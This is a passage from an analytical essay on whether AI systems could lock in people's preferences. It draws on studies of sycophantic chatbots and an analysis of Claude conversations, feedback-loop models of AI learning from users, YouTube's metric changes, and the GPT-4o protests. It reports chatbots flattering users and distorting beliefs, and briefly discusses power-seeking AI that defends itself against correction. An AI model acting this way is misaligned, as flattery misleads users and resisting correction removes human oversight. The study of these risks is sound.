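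Meanwhile, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged human company, because the drop in satisfaction was associated with how close the chatbot came to the people in their lives.

This study comes closest of those in this section to measuring the kind of change the lock-in argument depends on. People became more willing to turn to the product and less content with the alternative. A company that tracked only approval and use would see that as success.

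Still, both effects were only about 0.2 standard deviations. The shift in where people wanted to go for advice also appeared early and then persisted, as we might expect if they had simply learned that the chatbot was pleasant to talk to. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing, but it grew with the neutral version too. The final survey came at the end of the three weeks, so it can't show whether the effects would have faded after people stopped using the chatbot.

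Commercial chatbots might have stronger effects because many remember past conversations, whereas this one did not. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

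### Real conversations and their ratings

To see what happens outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues used another model to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values.

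Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

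In some of the conversations, people also relied heavily on Claude. Some treated it as a therapist or a romantic partner, and a few kept files of shared memories so that the relationship could continue across conversations. Others asked Claude what to do before almost every decision.

These figures mostly count risky situations rather than people who changed. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no sign of anyone taking on values that weren't their own. But they looked at each conversation separately, and would have detected such a change only if the user had mentioned it. This method would miss a gradual change in what someone wants over a year.

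Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky conversations became more common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or who chose to leave ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the risky part, since nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

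The ratings were very different when there were signs that harm had already happened. Users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs gave one more often than average, presumably because they didn't know that Claude had misled them. Training a chatbot on these ratings alone would therefore discourage the harms that users noticed but reward some of those they didn't.

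## How individual shifts could spread through a society

If a million people's tastes each shift by about 10 points in random directions, the average shifts by only about 0.01 points, because the changes nearly cancel out. If one system also pushes everyone one point in the same direction, that push moves the average a hundred times as far. Small individual changes therefore matter to a society mainly if something connects them.

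One system might shift many people's preferences in the same direction. People might pass their new preferences on to each other. Or developers might retrain a system on preferences it helped to form, so that each version builds on the changes the last one made.

### One system with many users

X's algorithm pushed its users in a common direction, moving an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a small change for one person, but if a whole country moved that far, an opinion with 48% support would rise to about 53%. X could not cause a shift that large across a country by itself, since most people don't use it and Democrats' views barely moved.

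Chatbots may be more likely than recommender systems to push everyone the same way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that recommender systems tailor their choices to each user, while developers mostly train language models on feedback pooled from all users. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for instance, reached many people within the same few days.

Personalized systems can move people's tastes in different directions and still produce changes that add up toward lock-in. Suppose a feed gradually moves the woman from furniture tutorials to restoration clips, and her brother from cooking lessons to cooking contests. A survey of what the public likes to watch might show no change. But both now want something closer to what the feed supplies, so both have less to complain about.

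### People influencing one another

The standard simple model of how opinions spread comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each period, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people they listen to. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that, under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same opinion, a weighted average of the opinions they started with. The weight on each starting opinion depends on who listens to whom.

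In a group of ten friends who all listen to each other equally, each starting opinion has a weight of 10%. If a feed moves one friend by 10 points before they start talking, the whole group ends up moving by 1 point. The average change is the same as if they had never spoken, so the conversation spreads the shift without making it larger. If the others admire that friend and give her opinion a weight of 40%, the group moves by 4 points. A system can therefore change a society by more than its direct effects suggest if it changes influential people, and by less if it changes only people nobody listens to.

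Under DeGroot's rule, an AI that everyone consults resembles a friend whose opinion carries a very large weight. Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that large groups following this rule get close to the truth as long as no one has too much influence. A widely used chatbot could break that condition.

In other models, people are more stubborn. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes one in which everyone partly keeps their original opinion, so disagreement never disappears. In another, people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to their own, and the population splits into separate groups. A shift that started in one group might then never reach the others.

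### An AI and its users learning from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models a more dangerous arrangement, in which an AI learns from the people it advises. One AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number, *μ*, such as how many hours a glue takes to set. In every round, each person takes a measurement that includes some random error. Each person also receives the AI's current estimate, and the AI receives every person's estimate. The people don't talk to each other.

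The precision of a belief measures how confident its holder is. When someone combines two independent pieces of evidence, she adds their precisions and gives the more precise one more weight in her estimate. The AI multiplies the precision of each person's belief by a trust weight, $\lambda_1$, and each person multiplies the precision of the AI's belief by another, $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 would mean accepting the other side's confidence without adjustment.

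If *p* is the precision of someone's own measurements so far and *q* is the precision of her belief after combining them with what she has heard, each round works like this:

$q_{person} = p + \lambda_2 \times (\text{the AI's last } q)$

$q_{AI} = p + (N-1)\lambda_1 \times (\text{each person's last } q)$

The person and the AI each mistakenly treat the other's reports as independent of their own. The AI's estimate already includes her opinion, which was itself influenced by the AI's last estimate.

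Suppose a group has 100 people and one AI, both trust weights are 0.11, and each person starts with one unit of evidence. The AI counts each person's report as 0.11 units and adds them up to get 11. Each person then counts the AI's estimate as 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units. This is more apparent evidence than she started with, although nobody has measured anything new. With weights of 0.09, the AI gets 9 units and each person gets back only 0.81.

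Each round trip multiplies the echo by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is 1.21, the echoes grow, and after 20 round trips the measurements from the first round have about 256 times as much weight in everyone's belief as those from the latest one. If it is 0.81, the echoes shrink, and the first measurements never have more than about 5.3 times the weight of the latest ones. Later measurements will then eventually outnumber the first ones and correct any early mistake.

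The paper proves that people's combined beliefs settle on the true value with probability zero if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1, and with probability one otherwise. The preprint states this theorem using $\hat\mu$, the average of someone's own measurements, but the proof concerns $\hat\nu$, the combined belief. The theorem makes sense for $\hat\nu$ but not for $\hat\mu$, because $\hat\mu$ approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

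The researchers also ran the model 15 times at each of three values. At 0.9, the group approached the truth. At 1.0, it also approached the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong answer.

### How wrong the group would be

In the theorem, a belief is false if it isn't exactly right, so a false belief can still be nearly correct. In the example with weights of 0.11, measurements from the first 20 rounds keep about 85% of the weight in everyone's final belief. Those rounds include 2,000 measurements by 100 people, and the random errors mostly cancel. If one measurement is typically off by two hours and only the people take measurements, the group will settle on a figure that is wrong by about three minutes.

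The result is more troubling if people make the same mistake at the start. If a faulty batch of glue made everyone's measurements four hours too long for the first 20 rounds, the group would still end up about 3.4 hours off, no matter how many good batches followed. Below the threshold, later measurements would gradually remove this error. The loop is therefore most harmful when something else has already pushed many people in the same direction.

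For a million people, trust weights of just over 0.001 would exceed the threshold. This does not make lock-in almost inevitable, because people and systems may trust each report less as a group grows. The researchers note that a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI averaged people's beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and the value would be $\lambda_2$. It would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

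The researchers extend the model to people with different levels of trust. Whether a runaway loop starts then depends on the sum of everyone's $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. In a group of 100, ten devoted users with both weights at 0.4 would contribute 1.6, enough to start the loop on their own. The AI's confidence would then grow exponentially and eventually overwhelm the other 90, even if their weights were only 0.01. The model probably makes people too easy to mislead in this respect, since a real person who watched an adviser become ever more certain for no apparent reason might start to trust it less.

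People in the model also have no evidence except their own measurements, so they can't look up an experiment or ask a carpenter. The model doesn't cover an AI that gets much better evidence than its users, for example by testing code to see if it works. The researchers acknowledge that fact-checking and independent AI abilities would work against lock-in, and say it is unknown how the opposing forces would balance.

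The theorem's biggest limitation for the question of whether people's wants could change is that *μ* is a fact. Fresh measurements keep pulling people's beliefs towards it, and below the threshold this pull is strong enough to overcome the loop. There may be nothing that similarly corrects a taste, such as the woman's preference for clips. This could make a loop in preferences harder to escape than one in beliefs, but the theorem does not show that, and it can't be used to determine which tastes would count as false.

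### Simulated opinions and real conversations

The researchers tested whether opinions would converge when people expressed them in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people, and took these agents' opinions on four subjects from a Reddit forum. The subjects included population decline and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the agents consulted an authority, played by the same model, which based its views on the group's. The researchers told the agents that the authority was an expert and told them how much to trust it.

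The group lost most of its diversity on all four subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 across eight runs. In the run about Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held similar views.

Some of this probably comes from the instructions. The researchers told agents to report their opinions in fewer than ten words, to take an unambiguous position, and not to call the issue complex. These instructions would discourage agents from adopting moderate positions. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how a group might converge without outside information.

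The same paper looks for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score was 1 if all the concepts were unrelated and 0 if they were identical. They focused on moral, political and religious concepts.

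For these concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included every subject, diversity fell for both models. They suggest it may sometimes rise because people find more ways to use a chatbot.

They also checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since developers might have trained the newer version on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

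These results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't establish one. The researchers write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions also differ in what they are good at, which may change what people use them for. The measure covers subjects, not opinions. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides will mention many of the same concepts, so a population could become more divided while its score fell.

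### Retraining on preferences the system has shaped

The same kind of loop could change what people like. Companies train chatbots on users' ratings, and people who have used a flattering chatbot for a year may rate the next one differently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* criticises current training methods for treating human feedback as something the model can't influence.

A chatbot might give slightly more praise than people ideally want, because people tend to pick the more flattering of two replies. In a made-up example, their ideal is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the chatbot gives 60. Before the next version comes out, their ideal moves a fifth of the way towards 60, reaching 52. If the company never retrains the chatbot, the ideal can't rise above 60. If the company does retrain it, the next version will again give 10 points more than the ideal, which is now 62. The ideal will then rise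 by 2 points with every version and pass 60 with the sixth.

Retraining chatbots on people's changed preferences can turn a limited shift into one that continues, if training keeps overshooting in one direction. Without that overshoot, a chatbot that gave people exactly the average of what they liked would not change that average, although people with unusual tastes would drift towards the middle. The studies in which real people talked to agreeable or persuasive chatbots didn't retrain the chatbots on the participants' changed preferences, so they can't show how large the effect would be.

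How quickly an AI is retrained may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to DeGroot's model. The AI trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In this model, beliefs always settle on a consensus without runaway confidence, but the consensus may poorly summarize what people originally knew.

Their main result is that if the AI updates too quickly, no reasonable range of training weights reliably improves on people learning from each other without it. "Reliably" here means across many possible patterns of friendship and AI use, since a developer won't know the exact pattern. A fast AI mostly picks up beliefs that people have already reinforced within their own groups, including beliefs it has just given them. If it updates slowly enough, some weights do help.

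Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones that specialise in a community or subject. In their model, local AIs improve learning even when they update quickly, because a mistake about one subject doesn't automatically spread to others. Replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject. This result also concerns beliefs rather than wants, but it suggests that a society with many different systems would be less likely to drift in a single direction.

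### Assistants that hold people to old norms

For a personal assistant, slow updating might be the greater danger. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each user has an assistant that keeps a record of her values. Her circumstances gradually change, and so do the values that suit them. She learns from her circumstances and from other people, but the assistant pulls her values towards its record, which is always somewhat out of date.

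The equations imply a simple result if everyone changes steadily and at the same speed. Let *v* be the speed at which circumstances change, *w* how strongly people learn from them, *α* how strongly the assistant pulls, and *r* how quickly it updates its record. People's values then trail behind the ones that suit their circumstances by

$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\right)$.

For example, new recording devices might keep changing when it is considerate to ask people's permission. If the suitable norm moves by 1 point a year and *w* is 0.2, people without assistants will be 5 points behind. People with an assistant whose pull is 0.3 and whose updating speed is 0.1 will be 20 points behind, or 10 points if the assistant updates three times as fast.

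Even then, people's values keep moving at 1 point a year. They lag behind circumstances but would eventually catch up if circumstances stopped changing, so this is not strictly lock-in. The lag could still do a lot of harm after a sudden change, such as an ecological crisis. Users in the model may keep trusting an assistant throughout, because it can closely match their values even when those values are out of date.

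The model assumes there is a best set of values for any given circumstances, although the researchers say they are making no ethical claim. Under this assumption, someone who refuses to adapt to a cruel society would count as lagging behind.

Freezing people's preferences and changing them are different dangers, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, requiring a feed to serve a user's original preferences removes its incentive to change them, but leaves it out of date if her preferences change on their own.

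### Culture and markets

A society's wants can also change without any one system learning from everyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, the state and culture. They expect AI-generated content to change which ideas and habits spread, possibly by exploiting people's weaknesses.

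*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, praises this argument's point that, until now, cultures have had to keep people productive enough to survive. A town where everybody stayed up all night watching videos would soon struggle to bake enough bread. If AI does the baking, that constraint disappears, and habits that would once have ruined a community can persist.

I find this persuasive as an account of how culture could lose a constraint on how it changes. It doesn't show which way culture would then change, so the argument still depends on some pressure towards harmful habits, such as competition for people's attention. AI would also make it cheaper to produce things that people value on reflection, such as good furniture tutorials.

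This differs from Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI because no system has to be trying to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper, says that readers often confuse the two, or accept the original paper's claims about the economy but avoid the implications for culture and the state.

Economists discussed how large systems shape what people want long before chatbots existed. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed models and evidence from economics, anthropology, psychology and history, and concluded that how a society organises its economy appears to influence people's tastes, values and psychological dispositions. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* gives a formal example in which people's attitudes to risk depend on how much risk the market has exposed them to.

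This makes it more plausible that AI could change what a whole society wants, since markets seem to have done so without anybody training them to. But the precedent is also somewhat reassuring, because markets have had centuries to shape people, and people who grew up with them have still formed trade unions and campaigned against child labour.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that all the feedback loops it describes increase the risk, and that it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people's responses to AI will depend heavily on how they interpret it, and that their fears about where it is heading could produce political movements and serious conflict well before that catastrophe.

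He is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. It is harder to say whether the opposition would be strong enough, because people who have come to like what AI gives them may not want to join. Jedlička himself lists such attachment among the mechanisms that could change the course of events, along with reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which would bring people into the opposition.

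## Whether people would stop objecting

The lock-in argument differs from older complaints about powerful companies and bad metrics in claiming that people would stop minding when AI systems serve them badly.

### From a gap to a repair

Correcting a system takes four steps. People have to feel that the system isn't giving them what they want, and say so. Then someone with the power to change it has to believe them and act.

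Changed preferences break the first step most directly, as they did for the woman who felt a gap of only 5 points when her feed had drifted by 50. People can also forget the alternatives. After two years without a good tutorial, she might still want to learn joinery but forget that a feed could teach her. Her wants wouldn't have changed, and one good video from a friend might be enough to make her complain again.

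People can also feel a gap and keep quiet about it. Clarke imagines an AI police service that minimizes complaints by offering better protection to people who don't file any. This gives people a reason not to complain, even though what they want hasn't changed.

Whether anyone believes a complaint depends partly on what everyone else says. If 95 users out of 100 give a feed five stars and the other five give it one star, the average is 4.8, and a manager who reads only the average will think the feed is a success. Clarke points out that people who think all is well can cite measurements, while people who think something has gone wrong may have only a vague sense of it. His real-world example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and help decide officers' pay and promotion. In one year, he writes, New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said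 in interviews that the true fall was about 40%.

Finally, users who like a system may oppose attempts to change it. So even someone whose standards haven't changed can be unable to get the system fixed, because other people's standards have changed.

People who don't object are easily confused with people who object to no effect. A bad feed may survive because its users have come to like it, which is preference change. But if it survives although millions of people complain, the cause is more likely to be money, weak regulators or the difficulty of acting together. The remedies also differ. A stronger regulator won't help much if the public doesn't want it to act, and reminding people what they used to want won't help if they already remember but are being ignored.

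### A model of drifting standards

A small model shows how adaptation could prevent an alarm. All of its numbers are made up. What a system delivers drifts away from what people originally wanted by 1 unit a year. Each year, people's standards also close a fraction *a* of the gap they felt the year before. If $g_t$ is the gap they feel in year *t*, then

$g_{t+1} = (1-a)\,g_t + 1$.

The gap grows until adaptation cancels the drift. That happens at $g = 1/a$, where people's standards move by $a \times 1/a = 1$ unit a year, as fast as the system does. Suppose people start to demand a correction when the gap reaches 5. These are the gaps that people with different rates of adaptation would feel:

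| Year | Standards never move (*a* = 0) | Slow adaptation (*a* = 0.1) | Fast adaptation (*a* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

People who adapt slowly reach the alarm level in year 7. People who adapt fast never reach it, because their gap can't exceed 4. After 20 years, the system has moved 20 units and their standards have moved 16. The dividing line is *a* = 0.2, where the ceiling on the gap is exactly 5, the alarm level.

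The speed of the drift matters as much as the speed of adaptation, because the ceiling is the yearly drift divided by *a*. If the system drifted by 2 units a year from the start, even the fast adapters would reach 5 in year 4. Slow drift is therefore harder to catch than fast drift, and a sudden change is the easiest to catch. This may be partly why OpenAI reversed its flattering update of April 2025 within days. Clarke makes a similar point about warning shots, which are early failures that alert people to a danger. People may ignore the warnings if AI changes the world too slowly, and may have no time to respond if it changes the world too fast. He is very unsure how these two effects would balance.

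People adapt at different rates. Suppose one person in ten has standards that never change, while everyone else adapts fast. In year 5, that tenth feels a gap of 5. If a tenth of the population is enough to start a correction, it starts then. If correction depends on the average gap, as it might in a company that tracks average satisfaction, it starts in year 15. If correction requires a majority, it never starts. The outcome depends at least as much on whether a minority can start a correction as on how quickly most people adapt.

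Even a successful correction may not restore the original aim. By the time the slow adapters object in year 7, their standards have already moved by 1.8 units. A company that closes the gap they notice will stop 1.8 units short of what they first wanted. If the same cycle repeated every seven years, the system would end up about 18 units away after 70 years, despite ten successful corrections.

Nobody has measured *a* for a real product. Nyhan and colleagues found little or no sign that Facebook users' tastes had adapted after several weeks of a different feed, which counts against very fast adaptation. But if people adapted at 25% a year, they would close only about 7% of a gap in three months, which an experiment of that length could easily miss. The model also uses the same rate of adaptation for every kind of gap, though people might get used to sillier videos and never get used to losing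 sleep.

### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube has replaced its main proxy more than once, which is some evidence that correction works. In its early years, it recommended whatever was popular, and later it ranked videos by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. The method rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

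That example comes from *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube. The company added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It accepted the fall in views, its old measure, because it thought watch time was closer to what viewers valued.

Watch time was also a flawed measure. In a post for video makers, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube wrote that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content". Goodrow later conceded that not all watch time is equal, such as when he stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars, and it trains a model to predict the ratings of people who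 don't answer.

This shows that a company can notice a bad proxy and change it without being forced. But the account is YouTube's own, and the changes also suited its business. In its post on watch time, YouTube mentioned that longer viewing would create more opportunities for revenue. Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* quotes the aim as long-term satisfaction, "so viewers keep coming back to YouTube". Misleading thumbnails are also an easy case, because a viewer feels cheated within seconds and has no time to adapt.

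A satisfaction survey is probably the measure most vulnerable to changing preferences. The woman might have given her clips two stars at first, and YouTube's method would have detected her dissatisfaction. Once she gives them five, the survey records an improvement, and if the company trains on her answers, it will show her more clips. Replacing watch time with surveys fixes the problem while people are dissatisfied with what they watch, but it could help to hide the problem once they stop feeling dissatisfied.

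YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone. Goodrow writes that some people may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company doesn't want to recommend them. Human evaluators identify such videos using published guidelines, and YouTube ranks them lower. According to Goodrow, this cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The guidelines don't change with viewers' tastes, but they cover misinformation and harmful content, not whether a hobbyist is still learning her hobby.

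### Users who would pay to be rid of a platform

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that many people object to a product they use every day. In 2023, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram, offering them choices that could have led to real payments.

The researchers first asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Active users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude from this that the platforms were making these users better off.

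The researchers then asked users to suppose that all participating students at the university, including themselves, would deactivate their accounts. This time, 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users were willing to pay for this to happen. On average, users would have paid $24 for four weeks without TikTok and $6 for four weeks without Instagram. The most common reason they gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out.

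A made-up case shows how both answers can be sensible. Compared with a month in which nobody on campus has TikTok, a student values a month in which everyone has it at $10 less, and a month in which everyone except her has it at $65 less, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She would therefore need $55 to leave alone, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave together.

The researchers asked students the same questions about map apps to test whether they simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. The students wanted to keep map apps, even when the choice applied to everyone.

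The study has weaknesses. Only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually unhappy with the platforms. The large-scale deactivation depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, which never happened, though participants in the Instagram survey put the chance at 45% on average. The answers also depended on which question was asked. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a month's collective break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for the break and 57% would prefer a world without the platform. And because the surveys took place in a single summer, they don't show whether opposition was growing or fading.

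Still, these results don't fit well with the idea that heavy use soon makes people content. A typical undergraduate in 2023 was in primary school when Instagram launched in 2010, so many of these students probably had few memories of social life without such platforms. Large numbers of them objected anyway. They could do so without remembering an earlier standard because they could imagine an alternative.

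In the company's logs, a student who opens TikTok every day out of fear of missing out would look the same as one who loves it. These users still feel a gap, but they would be worse off if they left while others stayed, so they don't quit, which would be their clearest signal. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. This could keep a bad product in use for a long time without changing anyone's preferences.

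### Laws and lawsuits

Some objections to social media have led to laws. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

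Australia's under-16 social media ban had changed little after three months. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to the regulator's figures in Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* reported that about half of the children who kept their accounts said the platforms had not checked their age. In a smaller study that Xinhua describes, between 15% and 19% of adolescents said they had used a fake account.

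So far, Australia looks like a case where people objected with little effect, but they haven't given up. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government said in June 2026 that it would double the maximum penalty. Fewer children now report a fear of missing out, an early result that is relevant to the students' trap.

Under-16s can't vote, so adults made this decision for them. In the model's terms, the people who acted were probably not the ones whose standards had moved furthest. The law restricts who may have an account, but it doesn't change what the feeds optimize for everyone else.

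In the United States, people have sued over the design of the feeds themselves. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in the first trial over claims that social media companies had designed their platforms to be addictive. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

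Thousands of similar cases are pending. Two teenagers whose claims formed the next Los Angeles trial said they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms around age 9. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers by the end of October, leaving Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only defendant. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

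Early exposure didn't stop these two from objecting. They are a highly selected pair, since people who grew up with a feed and are happy with it don't sue. But a lawsuit needs only one person with a complaint that a court will hear, so courts are a good example of how a minority can start a correction.

The largest result so far is Meta's settlement with nearly every American state in August 2026, worth up to about $18 billion. The states had accused Meta of using features such as infinite scroll and personalized recommendations to keep children online longer and earn more from advertising. That is close to an objection to the proxy itself. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists some of the terms. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent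 auditor will have wide access to information and may speak directly to the states.

A time limit reduces use, and it also gives a company less reason to make people want more. If a teenager can't spend more than two hours on Instagram and Facebook, Meta gains less from making her want to spend four. It still gains if she becomes more eager to spend the two hours there, or easier to sell things to.

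Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* reports that Meta did not admit wrongdoing and can keep its personalized recommendations and the algorithms behind its main feeds. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. But a teenager who has come to prefer the personalized feed may never choose the chronological one, so this part of the remedy works best for people who still object.

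Many people have complained about engagement-driven products, and governments and courts have acted. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that people stop complaining about these products after using them for years. But most of the complaints are about easily recognized harms, such as depression, eating disorders and compulsive use, and they usually concern children. Nobody has sued a platform over a less obvious loss, such as no longer being taught to repair furniture. The record also leaves out objections people would have made if their standards hadn't changed, so it is weak evidence about the subtler changes that the lock-in argument depends on.

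### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many considered GPT-4o flawed, but users protested its removal, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

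OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate it for themselves.

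The 0.1% probably understates how many people were attached to GPT-4o. If it is a share of all users, that total includes people on the free service, who couldn't choose the model after August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The figure is also daily, so it leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once a week. Even so, the great majority had stopped using it within six months.

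The model of drifting standards suggests why users might defend a system that has drifted. After 20 years, the fast adapters feel a gap of 4 between their standards and what they get. Their standards have moved by 16, so restoring the original system would leave them with a gap of 16 in the other direction. By their current standards, they would have good reason to oppose the change. The slow adapters in year 7 would welcome it, because it would reduce their gap from 5.2 to 1.8. Users would therefore find an early correction easier to accept than a late one.

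But the protests don't show that anyone's standards changed. A runner may complain when a company discontinues her favourite shoe, but we wouldn't conclude that the shoe had changed her values. People had built routines around GPT-4o and lost it suddenly. Many may also have liked its manner from their first conversation. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people who briefly tried several chatbots chose the sycophantic one.

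Some evidence points the other way. The same researchers found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot made people somewhat more inclined to take personal problems to it. Users who spent a year with GPT-4o might have changed more, especially those who treated it as a companion. To test this, researchers could randomly assign new users to a warm or a plain chatbot for several months, then let everyone try both and choose one. If those who had used the warm chatbot chose it more often than the others did, using it had probably strengthened their preference, although familiarity could explain some of the difference.

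Whether the protesters' tastes were new or old may matter less for correction than what their protests achieved. A fairly small group of paying customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back a product it had withdrawn. A minority can delay a correction as well as start one. The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI says the feedback also led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

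## Whether the change could be permanent without AI that seeks power

Keeping a chatbot on sale for six more months is far from lock-in. Over long periods, even a small chance of reversal adds up. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people start objecting to a bad system again and get it fixed. The system then has an even chance of being fixed within 69 years, and only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of correction would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

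AI systems that sought power might be able to push the chance that low by defending themselves, but it is less obvious that anything else could.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke imagines a world where AI does a very large share of the economy's work, but developers can make it pursue only goals that are easy to measure. He gives five reasons why people might fail to fix this.

Short-term incentives can keep a flawed but useful system in place, because an organisation that gives it up may fall behind those that keep it. Clarke's example is the software that American police departments use to predict crime. A chief who realised that it was biased against people of colour might keep it anyway, because dropping it could raise reported crime and hurt her career. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the example in the comments. He wasn't sure that someone who could weigh all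 the long-term effects would drop the software, since that would mean more crime and would still leave human bias. Clarke accepted this, but replied that each decision to keep the software might also entrench such algorithms and set a precedent for using more of them.

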